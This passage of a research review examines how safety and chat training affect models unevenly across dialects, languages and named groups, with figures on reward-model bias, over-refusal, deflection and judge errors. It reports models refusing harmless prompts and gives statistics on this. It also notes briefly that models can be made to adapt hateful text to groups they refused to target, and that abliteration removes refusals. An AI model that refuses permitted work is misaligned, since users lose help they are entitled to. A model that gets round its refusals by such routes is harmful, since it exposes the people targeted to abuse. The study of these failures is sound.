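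The small gap between dialects before fine-tuning may also be misleading. A base model that gets 5% to 8% of the answers right has little room to do better in one dialect than another. It may follow the conversation better in some dialects than in others and still fail in all of them because it does not answer in the expected form. Fine-tuning would then reveal an existing weakness, not cause it. Answer format did matter for one model, Qwen. Its chat version first appeared to get worse because it explained its guesses and ran out of the ten tokens allowed. When the researchers used the model's own chat format and allowed 100 tokens, accuracy improved and was again highest in US English.

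The pattern also did not hold for every model tested. Yi gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in US English and 2.4 in Nigerian English. Because the recordings feature different people and conversations, some of the gap may come from the hints rather than the dialects.

The models that Ryan and colleagues tested had gone through general chat training, which included more than safety training. The fine-tuning data was mostly ordinary instructions and conversations, and the preference data rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Other groups had released the models, so Ryan and colleagues could not retrain them without the safety examples. Their result shows that a common training process can benefit some speakers much more than others, but it does not show that safety training was responsible.

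### An uncensored Llama

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. In their main experiment, they used GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions in African American English, then gave both versions to seven models. Accuracy was lower on the dialect version in every subject group. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 63.1% to 54.4% in science and mathematics, and from 65.2% to 50.6% in the humanities.

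If safety training had caused this gap, removing it should have brought the dialect score back up. The team gave the dialect questions to an uncensored version of the same Llama model, which scored 47.3%, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version. If both models answered all 4,183 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about two points either way, so an improvement large enough to close the gap is very unlikely.

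This result is some of the best evidence against the simple claim that safety training makes models worse at understanding the dialect, but it has limits. Zhou and colleagues don't report the uncensored model's score on standard English, so readers can't calculate a difference in differences. Outsiders usually make an uncensored model by fine-tuning or editing a released one, so it may differ from a model that never had safety training. School and college questions also seldom involve dangerous topics, so the result doesn't show how often a model refuses requests written in dialect.

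The uncensored model did give simpler explanations, which scored 63.6 on a 100-point readability scale (higher means simpler), against 57.3 for the ordinary model's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that safeguards may limit a tendency to give simpler explanations to people who write in the dialect. But without a standard-English score, it is unclear whether the uncensored model writes more simply for everyone.

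Converting the questions into dialect by machine may have inflated the main gap. One question asked which statement about a remote procedure call is true, and the converted version read "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?" In a sample that the researchers converted back into standard English, 6.3% of questions had changed meaning. If the researchers found all the faulty questions this way, those questions could account for at most about four points of the gap, even if the model got them all wrong.

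### Dialect bias in reward models

In preference training, the scores often come from a reward model, which learns from examples where people, or sometimes another AI model, chose the better of two answers. If the reward model scores answers in one dialect badly, any model trained on those scores could pick up the same problem.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and converted the prompts and answers into African American English using translation rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. After conversion, the models picked the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models, and the largest was 7 points.

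Some of the mistakes involved safety. When asked where to have a sick dog put down, one model preferred a supportive answer if the text was in standard English and a flat refusal if it was in dialect. Another preferred to withhold a partner's phone PIN in standard English but to give it out in dialect. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either error is. They suggest the same weakness could make a model too strict in one case and too lax in another.

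The models also generally gave higher scores to standard English. When a prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored a standard-English answer above the same answer in dialect. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to respond in standard English to prompts written in dialect.

Results on human-written text were much less clear. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, without prompts. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English, and two showed no significant preference. Reward models don't normally score tweets without prompts, so this test is not decisive. But it leaves open the possibility that awkward machine translation caused part of the preference in the main experiment.

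*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a later study, found even less consistency. It tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer attached to both versions. Eight had a statistically significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, scores favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. The effects were small.

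A biased reward model does not necessarily produce a biased chat model. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model behind Starling ranked countries much as US citizens do in opinion polls, but Starling's own rankings stayed close to those of its base model. They suggest that the training prompts rarely touched on opinions about countries, so the reward model had little chance to affect them. Dialect is also rare in training data, so a reward model's dialect bias might likewise have little effect on the chat model. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same chat model once with a biased reward model and once with a corrected one.

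### What newer models show

The dialect gap persists in 2026. Yang gave reasoning problems in standard and African American English to chat models from four families, including GPT-5.5, and found lower accuracy on the dialect in every family. In a set of nine smaller open models, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Misspelling the standard version or translating it into another language lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points.

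Much of the gap probably predates safety training. Yang also tested nine base models, and all of them predicted African American English less well. Their loss was on average 0.56 higher per token, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high. Yang did not train any models, though, so the study cannot show how much each later stage adds.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides a rough comparison with the GPT-2 work. It tested six open chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real tweets and machine-written standard English versions. Perplexity on the dialect was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high as on standard English, which is close to the ratio of 3 for GPT-2 before detoxification and far below the ratio of 400 afterward. The texts differ from those in the GPT-2 work, and the audit included no base models, so this comparison cannot rule out damage from safety training.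 But these models show no sign of the extreme avoidance that GeDi produced in GPT-2.

Given the opening of a tweet in African American English, all six models still assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in the dialect. When asked directly which of the two continuations was better, most models also chose the standard one, but Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time.

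Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, made the most detailed before-and-after comparison. They followed ten open models through every public stage of training and measured whether replies took on features of the user's English. Base models picked up features of African American English only weakly, and OLMo-2-7B hardly picked them up at all after supervised fine-tuning. British spelling and informal style also became less common in replies, so dialect speakers were not the only users affected.

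When asked to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B produced features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. At least for these features, the ability was suppressed rather than lost.

Similar replies can conceal unequal training, however. Kou and colleagues examined direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that works from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety (*y*ᵥ) and one in standard English (*y*ₛ), and calculated how much the training step changed the log-probability of each, per token. If *r*ᵥ is that change when the user writes in the variety and *r*ₛ the change when the user writes in standard English, their measure is

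[*r*ᵥ(*y*ᵥ) − *r*ᵥ(*y*ₛ)] − [*r*ₛ(*y*ᵥ) − *r*ₛ(*y*ₛ)]

This measure is another difference in differences, and a positive value means that training favoured matching the user's variety more for users who write in it than for users who write in standard English. After adjustment for length and for how likely each reply was beforehand, the value was higher for British and Australian spelling than for African American English and Singlish in all ten models. The average difference was small, at about 2% per token. The agreement across all ten models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plans. In the planned analysis, the effect had the expected direction in nine models but was statistically clear in only two.

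Whether a reply in standard English counts as a loss depends on what the user wants. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Answering a dialect question wrongly is a clearer harm than answering it correctly in standard English.

Some users do want a reply that matches their dialect, but training a model to give one is difficult. Kou and colleagues repeated the preference training of a small OLMo model with extra pairs that rewarded African American English or Singlish. The model's behavior changed little until those pairs made up a third of the data. It then used more dialect with people who wrote in it, but it also began using dialect features with people who wrote in standard English. Pairs that penalized both this error and failing to match a user's dialect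 prevented the side effect, without detectably worsening the model's ability to follow instructions.

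## Before and after training: languages other than English

Most of the dialect studies could not separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of chat training. Yoon and colleagues tried to do this for languages by comparing safety-aligned models with versions that had lost their safety alignment. They conclude that safety alignment makes models less helpful in other languages than in English. Their detailed figures support this clearly for two of the four models they tested.

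### Safety Gain and Safety Cost

The team chose the most capable model from each of four open families: Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Qwen3 (32 billion). The main languages were English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each language *L*, the two measures are

Safety Gain(*L*) = *U*(unaligned, *L*) − *U*(aligned, *L*)

Safety Cost(*L*) = *P*(unaligned answer beats aligned answer | *L*)

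*U* is the percentage of unsafe answers to 315 harmful prompts. The cost is measured on 300 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. GPT-4o translated these prompts from English. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer to each prompt was more helpful, and it judged each pair twice with the order swapped. A cost of 50% means that neither version was more helpful on balance. The paper's Marginal Safety Cost is a language's cost minus the English cost.

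| Model | Cost, English | Cost, other five languages | Gain, English | Gain, other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 33.6 to 38.6 | 78.4 | 76.2 to 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4 | 34.0 to 41.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 to 61.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1 | 44.1 to 54.7 | 22.5 | 16.8 to 25.1 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4 | 43.8 to 55.6 | 72.1 | 65.1 to 72.4 |

With 300 prompts per language, the standard error of the difference in damage between two languages is at most about 4 points. Gemma's damage was 16 to 21 points greater in other languages than in English, which is far too large a difference to be chance. The same is true of Qwen2.5 in every language except Chinese. Llama's differences from English average only +0.6 points and could all be noise. In Qwen3, the damage was greatest in English and averaged 10.3 points less in the other languages.

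### A double penalty, or inactive safeguards?

Yoon and colleagues describe two patterns in these results. In the first, which they call a double penalty, speakers of a language other than English get less protection than English speakers and lose more helpfulness. Nine of the 20 combinations of model and language show this pattern, none of which involve Qwen3.

The loss of helpfulness is much better established than the loss of protection. In all four models, every language's Safety Gain is within 7 points of the English figure, and a 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points if the samples are independent. In Gemma, the Safety Cost was 20 points higher for Vietnamese than for English, but the Safety Gain was only 1.6 points lower.

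In the second pattern, a model refuses few harmless prompts only because its safeguards do not engage. The team explains Qwen3's results this way. A model that fails to notice when a prompt sounds dangerous will answer harmless prompts freely, but it should also answer more of the harmful ones. The Korean results fit this explanation to some extent, with 10.2% unsafe answers against 6.7% in English. The Thai results do not, because the rate of unsafe answers was the same as in English even though refusal of harmless prompts was 12 points lower. In Chinese, Qwen3 was safer than in English.

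Qwen3's small loss outside English may also depend on how the model runs. The figures above are for its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without reasoning first. The paper's full table has different Qwen3 scores, probably from the reasoning mode. In those scores, the other five languages average only about 1 point below English.

### How the researchers paired the models

The unaligned versions were public copies of the same models. Outsiders had edited these copies using "abliteration", which removes the internal direction behind refusals. Abliteration needs no further training, so it adds no new examples that might favour one language.

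However, the edit makes the costs harder to interpret. The cost was below 50% for Gemma and Qwen2.5 in all six languages, which means the judge generally preferred the aligned model to its edited copy. This is partly because editing weakened Gemma, whose average on five general tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2. The excess cost therefore means that the aligned model's lead was smaller in other languages than in English. Safety alignment may have done more harm in those languages, or the edit may have done more harm in English.

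The team checked the second possibility by comparing the same models on 300 ordinary prompts unrelated to safety. Qwen2.5's excess loss fell from 10.9 points to −0.1. Gemma's fell from 19.3 to 6.2, so the edit may account for about a third of the 19.3 points. Length also matters, because the edited Gemma's English answers were typically only 71% as long as the original's, while its answers in other languages were about as long. Among pairs of similar length, the excess was 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

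The refusal counts are easier to interpret because they do not depend on how well the edited model writes. On the hardest 100 harmless prompts, Gemma refused 22 in English, 33 in Korean, 37 in Chinese, 41 in Thai, 46 in Arabic and 53 in Vietnamese. The edited Gemma refused none in any language, so the difference in differences between Vietnamese and English is 31 points. Qwen2.5 refused 12 in English, 16 in Thai and 25 or 26 in every other main language. It is debatable whether some of these prompts are harmless, such as a request for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them, but the prompts were the same in each language, so that does not explain the gap between languages.

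Llama's small differences are weak evidence that its safety training treated languages equally, because the edit removed only part of its safety behaviour. The edited Llama gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful English prompts, compared with 84% for the edited Gemma. On one of the three sets of harmless prompts, the edited Llama refused 8 out of 100 English prompts, one more than the original Llama.

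The researchers made a cleaner comparison by training two models themselves from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, one with safety examples and one without. The safety examples were all in English. Contrary to the paper's main conclusion, Safety Cost was highest in English, at 57.9%, compared with 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because both models wrote it garbled.

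Yoon and colleagues point out that the edited Qwen3 gave a similar result, which suggests that editing did not create the pattern. But they had no such pair for Gemma or Qwen2.5, the models with clear excess damage. The result also fits the simple explanation that safety examples in English mainly affect answers in English. Whether the damage is greater in other languages may depend on each developer's safety data, which none of the three companies behind these models has published.

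### The Thai exception

Llama's Safety Gain was slightly larger in Thai (25.1 points) than in English (22.5), but smaller than in English in the other four languages. The researchers note that Thai is the only one of the five that Meta officially supports in Llama 3.3, and suggest that targeted work on a language reduces its Safety Cost. They describe the Thai cost as slightly above the English one, but in their detailed figures it is 1.2 points lower. The differences between Thai and English in both gain and cost could easily be due to chance.

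Results for French, which the team tested in addition to the main languages, count against this explanation. Meta also officially supports French, yet Llama's Safety Cost in French was about 60%, which is 10 points higher than in English and the highest of any language tested. Llama refused 33 of the hardest harmless prompts in French and 10 in English.

### English chat training and the fall in Bengali

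The general chat training that Ryan and colleagues studied also affected languages unevenly. Besides their dialect experiment, they gave the same families of Llama 2 and Mistral models two tests in nine languages. One was multiple-choice reading comprehension. In the other, the model had to write out the answer to a question, using a paragraph it was given.

Developers had aimed this training almost entirely at English, yet reading comprehension improved in most languages and never fell significantly. Written answers improved less consistently. Two of the four finished chat models, Tülu and Starling, improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four got worse in Bengali: Llama 2 Chat by 12.7%, Zephyr by 9.7%, Tülu by 8.2% and Starling by 0.8%. Tülu's average over the nine languages could have improved despite its loss in Bengali.

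The researchers trace these differences to the fine-tuning data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were not in English, although its developers had meant to train on English. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. The data included 23,293 examples in Korean but only 71 in Bengali, or about one in 19,000. Zephyr's fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, with four examples in Korean and none in Bengali.

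This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it by adding Bengali examples and training the model again. The scoring could also have contributed, because the automatic scorer relied largely on shared words, and a chat model that answered a Bengali question correctly in English would probably have lost marks. The training also covered much more than safety, so the result shows that performance can fall in a language with almost no fine-tuning data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety examples.

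### Why refusal rates mislead

Testing finished models in several languages is easier than finding or building unaligned versions of them. Such tests often report only refusal rates, which are hard to compare between languages.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced MORBench, a set of 8,400 harmless prompts in seven widely spoken languages. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. These figures alone do not show that over-refusal is mainly a problem for English speakers.

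But the languages had different prompts. A language model wrote them separately in each language, and the team then selected prompts whose internal representations suggested that a model would refuse them. This selection worked far better in English than in the other languages. It raised the share of prompts that Llama 2 13B refused from about 6% to 33% in English and from 5% to 6% in Chinese, while the Italian share stayed at 3%. Most of the gap therefore reflects the choice of prompts. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the opposite gap, refusing about 17% of the selected prompts in Chinese and 9% in English.

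Even with identical prompts, refusal rates don't count replies that neither refuse nor help. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts these replies separately. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmless prompts into African languages, and GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as an answer, a refusal or a deflection. The table averages the results over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick.

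| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6 | 47.8 | 12.6 |
| Swahili | 37.6 | 44.6 | 17.8 |
| Igbo | 34.4 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Hausa | 31.5 | 44.3 | 24.3 |
| Amharic | 31.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Chichewa | 31.3 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| Yoruba | 28.8 | 33.0 | 38.3 |

Yoruba speakers got the fewest answers, even though the models refused them least often and refused English speakers most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an extreme case. It refused 41% of the prompts in English and 15% in Yoruba, but deflected 12% in English and 46% in Yoruba.

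The English refusal rates look too high, though. GPT-5.2 supposedly refused 72% of these harmless prompts. The only judge instructions printed in the paper describe every request as harmful and include no label for an acceptable answer. If the judge, GPT-4.1, received similar instructions here, it may have mislabelled many helpful replies.

Akinode and colleagues attribute the deflections mainly to poor comprehension. That is plausible, and it would mean the models were weak in these languages to begin with. The study did not include versions of the models without safety training, so it cannot show whether safety training made the problem worse.

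### Safety training in several languages

One response to uneven safety is to train models on safety examples in more languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, designed a method for this and tested it on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They started from how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one. For a prompt *x*, a safe reply *y*ₛ and an unsafe reply *y*ᵤ, they define the "reward gap" as

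RG = (1/|*y*ₛ|) ln π(*y*ₛ | *x*) − (1/|*y*ᵤ|) ln π(*y*ᵤ | *x*)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a reply and |*y*| is the reply's length in tokens. In Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali, so the model barely favoured safe replies in those two languages. (Whether it still recognizes internally that a request is harmful is a separate question.)

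MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language closer to the original model's gap on the same example in English. A second term in the loss keeps the internal representation of English prompts close to what it was before this training. The training data consisted of only 100 prompts, translated into six languages.

MPO cut Llama 3.1's average failure rate on harmful prompts from 31.9% to 6.0%. Zhao and colleagues say that this did not reduce the model's general usefulness in other languages, and they support this in their main results with averages over those languages. The appendix gives the scores for each language. Accuracy on a translated MMLU fell by 0.6 points in English, 1.3 in Bengali and 1.9 in Swahili, and improved slightly in Japanese and Arabic. The average score on school maths problems in Chinese, Bengali and Swahili rose by 4.5 points, but nearly all of that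 came from a 12.8-point gain in Swahili, while Bengali fell by 0.4 points. After MPO, the model's usefulness mostly held up in individual languages, with small losses in the two that had the least training data.

Some of the rival methods did much more damage. The table gives Gemma 2's accuracy on the same 250 maths problems in four languages.

| Safety training | English | Chinese | Swahili | Bengali |
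|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.0 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 66.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.6 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 43.6 |
| CPO | 90.4 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 46.0 |
| ORPO | 90.4 | 80.0 | 65.2 | 49.6 |
| DPO | 89.2 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| MPO | 90.8 | 80.4 | 74.0 | 70.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy on a harmless test by 22.4 points in Bengali and 0.4 in English, a difference in differences of −22 points. The 95% margin of error on the Bengali loss is about 9 points. This is one of the clearest cases of local damage from safety training in any language, because the same model took the same test before and after. Gemma's failure rate on harmful Bengali prompts also rose from 20.3% to 23.2%, so the training did not make it safer in Bengali. Even so, its average on the translated MMLU rose slightly.

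The three damaging methods all train the model to reproduce the safe replies word for word, and the Bengali and Swahili replies came from Google Translate. DPO, or direct preference optimization, only makes the safe reply more likely relative to the unsafe one. Copying poor translations could have damaged Gemma's Bengali, but the researchers did not test this explanation. The same fine-tuning affected other models differently, raising Llama's maths score in Swahili by 13 points and hardly changing Qwen2.5's in Bengali.

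These tests of usefulness covered general knowledge, maths and conversation, but not harmless prompts that sound dangerous. MPO could have made a model refuse many more such prompts in Swahili without changing the scores above.

### Translation, weak ability and automatic judges

Translation can change how dangerous a prompt sounds. "Kill a Python process" sounds alarming only because "kill" has two meanings, and another language may use an unambiguous technical term. A literal translation could also make a harmless English idiom sound like a threat.

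However, poor translation is unlikely to explain the extra damage in Gemma and Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues estimated translation quality automatically, and Chinese scored lowest of the main languages but had the least extra damage in both models. Native speakers also rated samples of the Korean and Chinese prompts at almost 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original.

A model that is already weak in a language may have little ability to lose. The Qwen2.5 model that Zhao and colleagues tested solved only 6.4% of the maths problems in Swahili before any further training. Its score had little room to fall, so the lack of a drop doesn't show whether the training was harmless. The same weakness distorts safety scores. The team counted irrelevant replies to harmful prompts as failures, which gave this model a failure rate of 98% in Swahili, even though many of those replies were probably useless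 to an attacker.

Automatic judges also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six African languages label replies to harmful prompts, and compared the majority label with GPT-4.1's. The two agreed on 80% of replies in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Guessing at random among the three labels would give about 33%. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the majority label on 63% and 60% of the Amharic replies.

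GPT-4.1 may be misclassifying deflections as refusals. It classed 61% of GPT-4o's replies to the full set of harmful prompts as refusals, whereas native speakers classed 22% as refusals on a sample of only 50 prompts per language. Those prompts may have been harder than average, but the gap is large.

The judge seems more dependable for widely used languages. Yoon and colleagues had one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese check about 100 of GPT-5-mini's comparisons. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. No native speaker checked the comparisons in Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese, but a second judge, GPT-5.2, found similar extra damage in Thai.

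Unequal judging errors can create a gap between languages where none exists. Suppose that a judge labels each reply as a refusal or not, and gets a share *e* of both kinds wrong. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

If the true rate is 20% in both languages, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time in English and 25% of the time in Amharic would measure it as 23% in English and 35% in Amharic.

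A before-and-after comparison removes this false gap if the error rates stay the same, because the final *e* cancels out. But the measured change is only 1 − 2*e* times the true change. If safety training raised refusals by 20 points in both languages, the measured rise would be 18 points in English and only 10 in Amharic. Damage in the language the judge handles worst would then look about half as large as it is.

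## Matched prompts: which group is named and who is asking

Researchers can test whether a safety-trained model treats people equally even if they don't have a version without safety training. They write a request, make copies that differ in only one feature, and compare how often the model refuses each copy. That feature may be the group the request mentions, the user's stated identity, or the user's dialect. These matched prompts avoid the problem with MORBench, whose prompts differed from one language to the next.

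### What the design can show

Suppose a researcher has *n* requests, each in one version about group A and one about group B. The model refuses *b* of them only in the A version and *c* of them only in the B version. The difference in refusal rates and its standard error are

*D* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Requests that get the same treatment in both versions cancel out, so matching makes the comparison more precise. In an invented example, a model receives 800 requests in two versions, one naming group A and the other group B. It refuses about half of each set, with 100 requests refused only for group A and 60 only for group B. The refusal rates differ by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. With two unrelated sets of 800 requests, the standard error would be 2.5.

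A clear difference shows that the model treats the two groups unequally on those requests, but not that safety training is the cause, because the model may have learned this from its pretraining text. To test the cause, researchers would have to run the matched prompts on the model with and without a safety intervention.

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, came close to this with an intervention that needs no training, a safety system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request). They gave seven open chat models the beginnings of questions, such as "Why are" followed by one of 171 social groups, with and without the system prompt. Prompts about ethnic groups drew the most refusals. But the measured effect of the system prompt depended on how the researchers detected refusals. In Llama 2 13B, the refusal rate rose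 from 71.6% to 98.7% with the system prompt when they searched for stock phrases, but fell from 71.9% to 51.3% when they used a classifier.

### Why standard scores miss group differences

In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues trace over-refusal testing to XSTest, a 2024 set of 250 hand-written safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Later tests used language models to write many more prompts. OR-Bench, for example, has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are not.

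The main score on such a test is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. If few prompts mention a group, the model can refuse them often without raising this average much. Splitting the score by group would help only a little, because the requests also differ from group to group.

Tests for social bias can miss the problem too. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues point out in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) that researchers often discard refusals and score only the remaining answers. They asked three small models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and described the person as either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Some of these prompts invite prejudice, so a refusal may be reasonable,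 but they do so equally for both nationalities.

Including refusals in the bias test made it more misleading. When refusals were left out, an automated judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. Including them lowered the ratio to 2.03, because the judge rarely flagged polite refusals as biased. Llama's treatment of North Koreans therefore looked better because it refused prompts about them more often.

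Small details of the method can also hide a gap. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, Llama refused 58 of 60 times for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The keyword search at first missed 20 of the North Korean refusals because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the ratio would have been 1.15.

### Hateful requests about different groups

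Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 requests that a model ought to refuse, each with a blank for the name of a group. They filled the blank with each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. This produced 32,800 matched prompts, one of which is a request for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology firms. They gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

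All three models refused more often for some groups than for others. Jews and Muslims had the highest refusal rates among religious groups in every model, and Taoists had the lowest. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the lowest. Llama and Gemini complied least often with requests about transgender men and women.

GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. It refused 644 of the 800 requests for all five gender groups, whereas Llama did so for only 301. The size of the gap can be worked out from the paper's chi-squared statistics (χ²) using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no difference between groups to 1 for the largest possible difference. With three types of response (compliance, partial refusal and full refusal) and *n* responses in total,

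*V* = √(χ²/2*n*)

For gender, this gives 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama.

Gemini has a separate safety filter that developers can adjust, so Khorramrouz and Levy tested it at two settings. The same calculation for gender gives 0.19 with the filter off and 0.28 with the filter set to block only the most likely harms. The filter may therefore have made treatment less equal, but the researchers ran each test only once, and the overall mix of responses hardly changed.

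The researchers also tested 24 pairs of groups, such as "Mexican men", on half of the requests. When a model often refused requests about each group separately, its refusal rate for the pair usually fell between its rates for the two groups. When a nationality or religion had a low refusal rate, adding a transgender identity often raised the rate considerably. Because the effects did not simply add up, testing single groups would give a poor estimate of how a model treats people who belong to two of them.

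In these experiments, a high refusal rate is good for the named group, because the model wrote less abuse about them. The least protected groups were mostly majority groups, such as men and heterosexuals. This uneven protection is a failure, but a different harm from over-refusal. Measuring over-refusal would have required harmless requests, such as a wedding toast for a transgender woman.

The two harms could still share a cause. If a model has learned to associate a group's name with abuse, as in the biased-label explanation for GPT-2, it may refuse both hateful and harmless requests about that group more often. Khorramrouz and Levy's results fit this prediction for hateful requests but do not test it for harmless ones.

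Even the better-protected groups were not very safe. The researchers took hateful text that Llama had agreed to write about one group and asked it to adapt the text to a group it had refused to target. Human annotators judged that this worked about 90% of the time.

### Harmless tasks that mention a group

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave 16 open models harmless tasks, asking how a certain kind of person would label a text, for example whether a Black person would call it offensive. They used 15 such "personas", nine wordings and three tasks: judging whether a text is offensive, judging how polite it is, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

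On average, the models refused 14.68% of the time in the offensiveness task, 5.64% in the politeness task and 1.37% in the logic task. The offensiveness average is high mainly because two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, refused 77% and 87% of the time. The other 14 models averaged 5.1%, and the median of all 16 was about 2%, so the average overstates how often most of the models refused.

The same models also labelled texts for offensiveness without any persona. The table shows five models that refused more often when the researchers added a persona. The rates without a persona were calculated by subtracting the reported increases from the rates with one.

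| Model | Refused without a persona (%) | Refused with a persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 74.98 | 87.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.37 | 23.45 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.00 | 17.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03 | 13.18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.02 | 3.80 |

However, adding a persona also changes the question. When the prompt is "Would a Black person call it offensive?" instead of "Is this text offensive?", the model has to speak for a whole group rather than give its own judgment. A model might reasonably decline to do that, at least when it has room to explain why. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time when the prompt did not require a bare label, compared with 23% across all wordings.

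Comparing personas with one another avoids this problem. Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates were 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person, 8.4% for a transgender woman, 8.3% for a Muslim and about 4% for a man or an able-bodied person. The high rate for White personas suggests that any mention of race made refusals more likely, whether or not the group was a minority, though the rate was still somewhat higher for Black personas.

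Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas. In their analysis, the choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

Other persona studies report much larger gaps but change several features at once. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was asked to answer an abortion survey as different women. It refused 8.1% of the time for White personas and 75.0% for personas whose race was "Other". But the personas also differed in age, education and religion, and the model explained some refusals by saying the persona was a minor. Much of the gap may therefore be due to something other than race.

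In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models hateful posts in English with the instruction to "detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning". The user in this task wants to reduce harm. For example, a moderator might want to keep a comment's point without the abuse. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one set of posts to 32.5% for Mixtral on another.

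Im and colleagues then compared each type of target's share of the refused posts with its share of all posts:

*R* = (share of refused posts)/(share of all posts)

This ratio equals the refusal rate for posts about that target divided by the overall refusal rate. On average, it was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model with these average ratios refused 10% of all posts, it would refuse about 16% of posts about nationality and 8% of posts about gender and sex.

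The posts about nationality are different from those about gender, so these prompts are not matched. Refused posts were also more toxic than average in most of the tests, so nationality may have a high ratio because the abuse in those posts is worse. Rewriting each insult with a different target would separate the effect of the group named from the effect of toxicity. The refusal rates also include answers that completed the task but added moral advice, which is much less of a problem for a moderator than getting no answer.

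### Stating an identity or writing in dialect

Few people ask a chatbot to label texts on behalf of a group. Users more often reveal something about themselves, either by saying it or by how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two kinds of disclosure in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response.

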